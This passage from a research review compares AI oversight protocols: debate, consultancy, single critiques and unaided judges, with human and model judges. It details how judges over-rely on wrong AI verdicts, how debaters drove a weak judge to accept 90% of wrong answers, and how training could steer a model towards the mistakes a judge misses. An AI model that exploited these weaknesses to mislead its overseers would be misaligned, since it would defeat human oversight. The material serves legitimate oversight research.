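Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In their view, a protocol should make honesty pay better than deception, so they measure the rewards that the stronger model would earn. They run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other it argues for the false answer, and p<sub>F</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

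log p<sub>T</sub> − log p<sub>F</sub>

If the judge puts 0.8 on the true answer after an honest agent's case and 0.6 on the false answer after a dishonest agent's case, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to one.

OpenTrust, the imaginary protocol whose judge believes whatever the model says, scores high on accuracy. Its agent score difference is zero, because the judge believes the truthful and the lying agent equally (log 1 − log 1). Using this difference also removes the need to decide how often a consultant should argue for the wrong answer. If the consultant chooses its own side, that frequency depends on how honest today's models are, and future models may be less honest.

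An unaided judge ignores the agent's arguments, so the agent does best by saying what the judge already believes, and the score is positive only when the judge already leans towards the truth. In a debate where identical models speak at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever side the agent is on. The two probabilities then add up to one, and the score depends only on the probability the judge gives the true answer. If that probability is 0.8, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.2, about 1.39.

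In their trial on school mathematics, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, because logarithms become infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and the unaided judge scored 1.24. A single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23, so the agent had no more reason to be honest than if the judge had ignored the argument. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative, and debate's lead over the unaided judge is modest.

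One weakness of the score is that it relies on models being able to lie convincingly when told to. Another is that the logarithmic version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who gives the truthful agent 0.08 and the lying one 0.06 earns the same 0.29 despite believing neither.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define the score for an agent that defends an answer, and a critic need not have an answer of its own. They don't propose extending the score to critics, but the extension can be inferred from their definition. A critic does take a position on whether an answer is right, so researchers could run it once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to mislead. Suppose it reviews the faulty leap-year program. When honest, the critic points to 1900, and the judge might assign a probability of 0.9 to "wrong". When misleading, it approves the program,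 and the judge might assign 0.7 to "right". The critic's score would be log 0.9 − log 0.7, about 0.25. Researchers would need to score right and wrong answers separately, because if most answers were right, a critic could get the judge to believe it by approving everything.

This would show whether the critic has a reason to be honest, but developers mainly want to know whether the proposer has one. To measure that, researchers treat the critic as part of the protocol and compare the judge's belief in a right answer with the judge's belief in a wrong one, after a critique of each. If the acceptance rates from the 100 answers are used as beliefs, the score is log 0.825 − log 0.4, about 0.72, for Judge B and zero for Judge A. The score depends on how the critic behaves when the proposer lies. If researchers instruct the critic to be honest, they exclude the case in which both models want to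 mislead the judge.

### What a verdict costs

Protocols also differ in how much of the judge's time they take. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters completed about 25 ratings an hour on the full set of sentences. The average was about 14 in a later round, in which nine of the ten groups had some form of help. The sentences in that round were also harder, so the help explains at most part of the difference.

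Adding people can improve verdicts without any protocol. A majority vote over an average of 5.5 unaided ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. A protocol that uses five people therefore has to beat a majority vote of five unaided people. Wen, Lou and colleagues match effort in this way in their comparisons. The stronger model's effort needs a similar control, and Elasky and colleagues tested one by adding a second consultant.

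Using models as judges removes most of the human labour, but the number of model calls grows quickly. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls, or more than 4,000 per question, across all their protocols, judges and variations.

Estimating the false positive rate takes a particularly large number of questions, because only the wrong answers count towards it. Judge B's rate of 40% is based on 20 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for its accuracy. If consultants are right 84% of the time, a task with 128 questions also contains only about 20 wrong answers.

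### Good verdicts and good training signals

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between using an oversight protocol to catch a model's errors as they happen and using it to train the model on the judge's verdicts. All the scores above come from models that had not been trained under the protocol being tested. They are direct evidence of how well a protocol catches errors, but only indirect evidence of how well it works for training, because a model in training adapts to the judge.

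Suppose that Judge B's 8 false positives all contain one kind of mistake, which it never notices, and that it always catches the mistakes in the other 12 wrong answers. Training a model on its verdicts discourages the mistakes it catches but not the kind it misses. Eventually all the model's wrong answers may contain the kind of mistake that Judge B misses, raising the false positive rate from 40% to 100%. If Judge B instead overlooks wrong answers at random, every kind of mistake earns a reward 40% of the time and a right answer 82.5% of the time, so training favours right answers. The four counts, and therefore accuracy, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, are the same in both cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst agent score differences as well as the average, which could distinguish the two cases.

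Test-time scores can also understate how well a protocol would work after training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage in debates because developers had mostly tuned them to answer questions directly. They also note that developers had trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side less convincing than a model trained to win. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters whose training under the protocol has converged.

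Kenton and colleagues tried to approximate training by having the debater write four versions of each speech and select the most persuasive. This seemed to make the debaters more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate, which they call a mildly negative sign. They also found that stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate judges.

Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusions to test-time verdicts because better labels do not guarantee that a model trained on them will improve or stay reliable. Rebuttals did not change their judges' verdicts but could still help in training, for example by giving the models more varied arguments to learn from.

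## Human raters given evidence, reasoning or a debate on the same claims

Few studies have had people judge the same answers with several different kinds of help. The main exception is a trial at Google DeepMind, in which Jain and colleagues asked online raters whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, about phosphorus and nitrogen in an answer on why some lakes are green, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct. The raters could search the web themselves, so no evidence was hidden from them.

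The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into its factual claims.
2. Search the web for material for or against each claim.
3. Pick out short quotations, which had to match the search results word for word.
4. Explain, claim by claim, whether the quotations support it.
5. Rate each claim and then the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

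The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They used the majority verdict as the assistant's rating and the share of runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence "accurate", the assistant's rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, a much higher share than the unaided raters. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed accepting its confident ratings and sending only the other sentences to people. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters was right about 71% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The comparison between kinds of help covers these 280 sentences.

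### What each group saw and how it did

Ten separate groups rated the sentences. One had no help, and eight saw different parts of the assistant's output. The last group saw two complete outputs side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Jain and colleagues call this condition a debate, though it has only one turn and no replies. In the table, "judgments" are the assistant's ratings, and "confidence" is the figure described above. Every group that saw evidence also saw the search results.

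| What the group saw | Accuracy | Accuracy where the assistant was wrong, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant difference |
| Evidence | 73.3% | No significant difference |
| Evidence and reasoning | Slightly above no help | No significant difference |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Slightly above no help | No significant difference |
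| Overall judgment | Slightly above no help | No significant difference |
| Overall judgment and confidence | Slightly above no help | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | Significantly worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | Slightly above no help | Significantly worse |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant difference |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group. The statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which also fits the group's separate scores on the sentences that the assistant got right and wrong.)

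Only evidence scored significantly higher than no help (p = 0.023). This is weak support because it is the best of nine comparisons with the same unaided group, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below 0.0056. Evidence scored more than eight points higher than debate, and this difference is better established (p = 0.003). Debate scored below no help, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

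Search results without selected quotations hardly helped, so the assistant was probably useful because it chose the passages that mattered. Adding its reasoning did not help further. Raters in every assisted group took longer per sentence than unaided raters, and those who saw only search results took longest.

### Where the assistant was right and where it was wrong

Jain and colleagues looked for over-reliance by comparing each group with the unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong. They report the differences as regression coefficients, and converting these to percentages gives rough results for three of the groups. Figures marked "about" are estimates.

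| Group | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | about 88% | about 43% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 58% |

A full explanation with a verdict helped raters most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Debate made little difference either way. Jain and colleagues describe the debate result as low over-reliance combined with under-reliance, since raters who saw arguments for both sides lost the benefit of an assistant that was right more often than not.

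The table also shows that the results depend on which sentences are chosen. At these rates, the full explanation gains roughly 17 points when the assistant is right and loses roughly 19 when it is wrong, so it breaks even if the assistant is right about 53% of the time. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, and the net gain was small. The same explanation would help much more with a more reliable assistant, and some of the more leading forms of help did beat evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. The ranking in this trial therefore applies to questions on which the assistant is nearly guessing.

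The raters' over-reliance was significant only when they saw the overall judgment with either a confidence figure or the evidence and reasoning. The exact boundary matters little because the coefficients on either side of it are close. The coefficient for judgment with confidence, which is significant, is −0.356, and those for the groups without significant over-reliance go as low as −0.343.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern in an earlier fact-checking experiment. Eighty online participants, sixteen in each condition, checked twenty claims each. People had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool others, and half were true. Accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with ten passages found by a search system and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT that included a verdict. Reading the explanation took about one minute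 per claim, and reading the passages took about two and a half.

ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. When it was right, participants answered correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% without help. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 35% of the time, compared with 49% without help, an over-reliance of 14 points by Jain and colleagues' measure. Participants spent about as long on the misleading explanations as on the sound ones. Many said they trusted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or because they knew nothing about the subject.

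Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce over-reliance. One group read an explanation of why the claim was true alongside an explanation of why it was false, and another read both the passages and the explanation. Both methods significantly reduced it, but neither made people more accurate than reading the passages alone did.

Showing evidence next to an explanation did not prevent over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind, where raters still followed wrong verdicts. One likely reason is that the assistant picked its quotations on the way to its own conclusion, whereas Si and colleagues used a separate search system that did not give verdicts. How readily people turn to the evidence may also matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, summarises a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which 64% of participants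 opened both evidence passages for every claim and three opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study, and some participants used the passages to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

### Better pay and more practice

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, offering a bonus equal to the raters' hourly pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. If people over-rely on help because checking it is tiresome, a bonus should make them check more. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (p = 0.049), but did not rise significantly overall. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgments still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the assistant got wrong. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unaided raters (72.4% against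 68.9%, p = 0.35).

A later round covered all 1,918 sentences and was open to everyone who had taken part before. The raters had improved with experience. Unaided, they were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences. Evidence did not significantly help them, and the complete output with judgments and confidence lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

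The later groups were less cleanly separated than the first ten because the same person could work in several conditions. The loss is still hard to dismiss, since it matches the earlier finding about wrong verdicts. A rater who is right 74% of the time has more to lose than a less accurate rater by following an assistant that is right 60.5% of the time. The most useful form of help therefore depends on the judge's skill as well as the helper's, and results from a trial with newcomers may not hold for experienced raters.

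### What the trial says about critique, decomposition and debate

None of the ten conditions isolates a critique. The closest is the reasoning with judgments. When the assistant rated a sentence inaccurate, raters read which claim failed and why, much as they would in a critique. When it rated the sentence accurate, they read a defense of it. Raters always received the quotations along with the reasoning, so any effect of a written objection is mixed with the effect of the evidence. Jain and colleagues could have come closer to isolating a critique by comparing sentences the assistant rejected with those it passed, but their main analysis divides the sentences by whether the assistant was right.

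The trial did not test decomposition separately either. The assistant split every sentence into claims, and some raters saw the list as part of the reasoning, with an explanation attached to each claim, but no group worked from the list alone. A single rater also judged each whole sentence, so the work was not divided among people as it was in Ought's experiments. The trial does show that a system can decompose an answer internally and still mislead the person who reads the result.

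The debate condition was a weak version of debate. Nobody trained the assistant to argue for a chosen side. The team picked two of its 50 runs on each sentence, the best-scoring one that concluded "accurate" and the best-scoring one that concluded "inaccurate", and showed raters both. Neither text answered the other, so raters had to work out where the two conflicted, something rebuttals are meant to make clear. The pair was also twice as long as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters stopped reading.

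This method also depends on disagreement among the assistant's runs, since there is no second side to show if all 33 usable runs agree. It could work for the low-confidence sentences but would fail on sentences where the assistant was confidently wrong, and those are the mistakes an overseer most needs an opponent to expose. The result is fair evidence against showing raters two unconnected fact-checks, but weak evidence about debaters who have learned to find the flaw in each other's case.

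In the terms of the earlier experiments, a single output with reasoning and a verdict is an open consultancy, because the assistant argues for whatever it concluded. The debate did worse than this consultancy when the assistant was right and better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues found the same tradeoff with model judges when they compared open debate with open consultancy.

### Judges who expect the system to be right

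Jain and colleagues repeatedly warned their raters that the assistant could mislead them. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (July 2025, later presented at AAAI) instead study judges who have good reason to trust the system. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The researchers told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. A judge who always agreed with the model would score 75%, so a form of help is useful only if judges score higher than that with it.

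The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 online participants answered four questions each, stated a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time before any help. Those who then only questioned the model reached 69%, significantly below the 75% that the model scored alone (p = 0.003). Those who also read the two arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score or the other group's. Compared with the other group, people who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This last analysis was unplanned,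 and each person saw only one such question, but the direction agrees with Si and colleagues' result for explanations on both sides.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model's initial answer was wrong but the participant reached the right one. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from what it said under questioning. The researchers doubt that catching contradictions would work on a model that was good at deceiving people, or on one whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

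The second experiment used 106 freelancers in order to have more committed judges. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the matter online for about twenty minutes without using a chatbot. One group also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide the research. In the example about a Lojban translation, the first question was about the exact meaning of the word on which the answer depended.

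The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The study ran in two waves with different instructions and pay, and in the first wave the guided group did significantly worse. The guidance was poor, which is part of the explanation. Experts examined the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

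After trying for twenty minutes to verify a wrong answer from the model, participants were on average more confident in it than before they started, although their confidence in right answers rose more. Some said they took the lack of information that "specifically disputed" the model's answer as support for it. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

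Ten other people did the same research without seeing any answer from the model. They averaged 73%, almost the same as the participants who saw its answers, but their scores varied two to three times as much. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 participants who saw the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The narrower spread among the assisted participants would be expected if most of them followed the same model's advice. Ten people are too few to prove that the advice held back the best judges, but the possibility matters for any protocol that begins by showing the judge an answer, as every critique does.

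The same researchers reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable assistant scored higher than either the assistant alone or people working unaided. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing at all. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy would beat either party alone as long as people know things that the model does not, even if nobody assesses the model's arguments. Another possible explanation is that people talk longer about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear in the reading test, where the time limit kept people from reading the whole story and so from knowing the answers.

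The paper recommends open consultancy as the standard baseline in experiments with people. When it appeared, the researchers knew of no published protocol that had outperformed open consultancy by a frontier model with human judges. The DeepMind trial comes close to an exception, since raters given only the evidence scored 73.3% and those given the full explanation and verdict scored 69.8%, but the difference was not significant.

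They also warn that a model's answer can influence a judge who hasn't read it. Someone checking whether a powerful system is telling the truth about its own goals can guess what it will claim, and may already be inclined to believe it because it is right about so much else. They call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest that experimenters create it on purpose by showing judges the system's answer before any protocol begins.

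A list of research questions and a debate between two pre-written arguments are both simple forms of help. The researchers did not test debates with several turns, and they say their null results have little bearing on whether stronger protocols are promising.

### Trials of longer debates with people

No published trial appears to have given some people a critique and others a debate or a consultancy on the same questions. In the recent trials that compare debate with consultancy, the consultants defend a wrong answer half the time, which favours debate.

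*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and had to assess factual claims about it. In both groups, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and fewer people abandoned a true belief for a false one. The benefit was larger for people who already accepted the consensus. For the doubters, debate mainly reduced overconfidence.

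Carro and colleagues also recorded what participants believed about each topic beforehand, and made sure that about half started with a false belief. They then tested whether a debate on one point would correct a person's view of a related one. For example, someone might read a debate about the American ban on supersonic flights and then answer a question about an accident in 2000 involving a supersonic airliner. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate. Afterwards, it was 58.43% on the related question, which is not significantly better than guessing and is close to the 57.61% accuracy of people who answered about the point debated.

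Their participants' confidence was more informative than that of the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers. After a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. A developer could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to trust, but would need another way to judge most of the questions.

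## One critique against a full debate with the same model judge

Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research ran two sets of experiments in 2026 in which a weak model judged the work of stronger ones, and the results seem to contradict each other. In February they reported that debate usually made the judge less accurate. In May, with Naman Goyal, they reported that debate helped three of five judges, and that a single critique helped those three about as much as the whole debate.

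### Seven formats in February

Elasky and Nakasako used two sets of tasks whose answers a program can mark. BigCodeBench+ is their corrected version of a collection of Python problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-mini wrote answers for GPT-5-nano to judge, and Qwen3-8B wrote answers for Qwen3-4B.

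The judge solved the problem alone in one of the seven formats. In the other six, it saw one or two proposed answers, with no arguments, with a consultancy or with a debate. Consultants defended their own answers without responding to anyone. In a debate over one answer, a critic argued with the proposer, and in a debate over two, the proposers argued with each other. Each debate had two rounds of speeches, and both sides wrote at the same time.

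Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, covering two tasks, two model families, one or two proposers, and speeches written in a single draft or chosen as the best of four. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one. The one exception was ARC-AGI with one GPT-5 proposer and four drafts, where judges were right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. With a single draft in the same setting, they were right 72.6% of the time with debate and 78.0% with consultancy. On ARC-AGI, choosing among four drafts improved accuracy by up to 7.5 points with debate but hardly at all with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako see this as a speculative hint that training the debaters might help.

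Judges who saw only the answers did at least as well in nearly every condition, and on the programming tasks they were significantly more accurate than judges who read either kind of debate.

Debate did the most harm when both proposed answers were wrong. On programming tasks with two GPT-5 proposers, the judge reached the right verdict in 11% of these rounds after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. Its false positive rate on those tasks was 30% with the bare answers, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave on the bare answers. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right, although the rules allowed it to reject both.

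The GPT-5 proposers were both right in 82% of the programming rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right. In May, Elasky and colleagues attributed the 90% to faults in the benchmark. One problem asks for a series of values between two dates, both included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the test accepts only nine. If two programs return ten values, both fail, and a judge who reads the problem correctly and accepts them is counted as making two false positives. In February the team had found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 problems and ambiguous descriptions in 208. A fuller review for the May paper changed 768 problems.

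Faulty tests cannot fully explain the gap, because they also affect the verdicts after a consultancy. They would produce a gap this large only if debates were better at persuading the judge that the programs did what the problem asked, and in those cases the debate would have been working as intended. It is also unclear which problems the judge saw, since the February post names the team's corrected benchmark and the May paper names the original. Until someone repeats the experiment with reliable tests, the 11% is weak evidence of how easily a debate misleads a judge, though that danger is serious.

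### One proposer and one critic in May

The May experiments used one proposer, one critic free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and both wrote further speeches after the critic's opening statement. The instructions describe the exchange as a collaborative review in which both speakers win if the solution is right and the critic says so.

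Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. They cut the speeches in two ways, so that the judge saw either the answer without the consultant's defence or the answer with the critic's opening statement but no rebuttals. The second version is the closest this literature comes to a direct test of one critique against a debate.

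The table gives macro-F1 for each pair of models. The judges' scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that the team rewrote in June. The critic's score is calculated from the counts in the May paper and shows how well the critic's own "agree" or "disagree" would have done as a verdict.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Critic's own verdict | Judge: bare answer | Judge: consultancy | Judge: one critique | Judge: full debate |
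|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

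Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and the Gemini pair, and by 15.7 points for the Opus pair. The intervals for the Gemini and Opus results, both on ARC-AGI-2, are wide, at about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. The gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair showed no effect, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to three to five points.

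Rebuttals made no measurable difference for the three judges that benefited. Their verdicts after one critique matched their verdicts after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Excluding the proposer's answer, the single critique cost between about a quarter and a half as much as the full debate. Only the smaller Qwen judge often changed its verdict after reading rebuttals. It switched from rejecting an answer to accepting it 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times, but its score stayed about the same.

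Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report accepted wrong answers as a share of all verdicts. Converted to a share of the wrong answers, the false positive rate fell from consultancy to debate by roughly these amounts:

- from 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen judge
- from 49% to 22% for the Gemini judge
- from 70% to 47% for the Opus judge

The Opus judge accepted almost half of the wrong answers it saw, even after a debate. The critique also corrected the judge's tendency to reject right answers when unaided.

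### When a critique helps

Models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, and this was true of all five proposers. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and recognised whether an answer was right in 76% to 91% of cases. Two of the judges still gained nothing from a critique, so this advantage alone does not guarantee that a critique will help.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successes and failures differed instead in whether the critic classified answers better than the unaided judge, which sees only the answer. In the table, the critic's lead over the unaided judge is 20 points for the larger Qwen pair, 18 for Gemini, 12 for Opus and about one for the smaller Qwen pair. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge.

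Elasky and colleagues also require the judge to check what the critic says, not just repeat it. Two of their programming examples illustrate the difference. In one, a program has to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. A tree with three points has a total of at least 5, because the branch starting at the root contains all three points and each of the other two starts a branch of at least one. The proposer's program rejected only totals below 3.

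Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and one trivial case and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it. In the other example, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

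Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges checked by having Claude Opus read each transcript and fill in a questionnaire, including whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so. Each range covers two formats.

| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
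| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking when given a critique. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but no person checked the questionnaires behind these rates, and for the programming tasks they cover only a sample of transcripts. In both of these pairs, the critic also wasn't clearly better than the judge. No pair had a clearly better critic and a judge that failed to check, so it isn't known whether checking matters separately.

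The June post casts further doubt on the second requirement. It compares the judges' recall, roughly the share of cases a judge got right, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge appeared to check nearly everything, yet its recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues caution that the critic's mistakes probably fall on harder problems, but they still conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. A judge can do some work of its own and still follow the critic's lead, for instance by testing only the input the critic chose.

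The scores fit that reading, since each of the three judges that benefited from a critique scored within about three points of the critic itself. A developer could have used the critic's verdict without the judge and lost little. A separate judge is worth having only if the critic might mislead, and no critic in these experiments had an incentive to.

A critic can also make an honest mistake. By the published counts, the Gemini critic endorsed about 22% of the wrong answers written by another copy of itself, the larger Qwen critic 27% and the Opus critic 51%. After a debate, the judges accepted 22%, 33% and 47% of wrong answers, respectively. In the May results, as in February's, the judge mostly accepted mistakes that the proposer and the critic shared.

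### A second consultant and a different prompt

Debate gives the judge more to read than consultancy does and uses more computation, which might explain the gain. To control for this, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended a separate answer without seeing the first consultant's work. They tested this only on programming, with the two Qwen pairs. The larger pair's macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance (p = 0.24), and the smaller pair's fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

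The control makes it unlikely that extra computing explains the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate. The other Qwen pair gained nothing from debate, so there was no gain to explain, and the team left the ARC-AGI-2 pairs for later. The second consultant also worked on a different answer. A closer control would put the extra computing into the same answer, for example by asking the judge for several independent verdicts and taking the majority.

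Debate's lead over consultancy depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt warned the judge that proposers defend their work out of self-interest, and required it to trace the program on its own and find a concrete failing input before rejecting. Elasky and colleagues removed these passages and reran the larger Qwen judge. Its score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and its score with debate barely moved, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure for this pair. The strict prompt had apparently pushed the judge to overrule correct answers, which made debate look better than it was.

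Debate's lead over consultancy shrank further with a stronger judge. When Qwen3.5-122B was the judge as well as the proposer and critic, debate led by 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, though the 1.9-point lead could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With the simpler prompt, showing the judge one critique still beat showing it only the answer by 5.7 points, even though the critic and judge were the same model. Elasky and colleagues suspect that part of the critic's advantage came from differences between the instructions for the two roles. If so, a developer might get some of the benefit by rewriting the judge's prompt.

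The simpler prompt did not help every judge. The gpt-oss judge scored lower with it in all four formats, partly because the software could not read as many of its verdicts. The team did not try the simpler prompt on ARC-AGI-2, so the gains for Gemini and Opus might also shrink.

### Why February and May disagree

The change of metric is the easiest explanation to rule out. The February study reported accuracy and the May study reported macro-F1. A reader of the June post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because consultancy makes judges lean towards accepting. The team replied with results on other metrics. On accuracy, debate still led consultancy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus, and the two pairs without a gain still had none. On balanced accuracy, debate led by 13 to 14 points. The February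 study's 90% false positive rate would also look bad under any reasonable metric.

The number of proposers explains more. A judge with two answers has to consider that both may be wrong, and in February the judge seldom did. In June the team added that it had stopped using two proposers because the debaters had no reason to engage with each other when the judge scored each only on its own answer. But the number of proposers cannot account for everything, because in February debate also fell behind consultancy with a single proposer (72.6% against 78.0% on ARC-AGI).

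The models probably matter most. The February judges were the small models GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B judged again in May, for a stronger proposer, and again gained nothing from debate. The judges that gained were larger and newer. If a judge has to reach a certain level before it can use a critique, the February judges may have been below it. But the February post doesn't report how well its critics classified answers, or whether its judges checked them, so nobody can test the May explanation against the February results.

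Between the two studies, the team replaced the models, both benchmarks and the prompts. It also formulated the two requirements after seeing which pairs had succeeded. In the original version of their post, Elasky and colleagues call the critic's lead over the judge "a good explanation of our experimental set, not a law established at scale", and five pairs are too few to support a stronger claim.

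The June post reports tests of three of the same model families on contest mathematics. One critique raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 0.64 with the bare answer to 0.71. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with the bare answer, 0.73 with one critique and 0.75 with a full debate. Debate beat consultancy for this judge only because consultancy lowered its score to 0.68. The smaller Qwen judge scored 0.63 with either the bare answer or one critique, and 0.58 with a full debate. By the team's measure, which compares debate with consultancy, debate helped in five of all eight combinations of models and task, but a critique clearly improved on the bare answer in only four.

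Two of the three original successes were on ARC-AGI-2, and repeating them with current models would be difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 each got about 45 of the 120 puzzles wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 results table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. At that rate, a proposer would get about six puzzles wrong, too few to measure whether a critic helps a judge find the errors.

### Replies, and critics that learn to win

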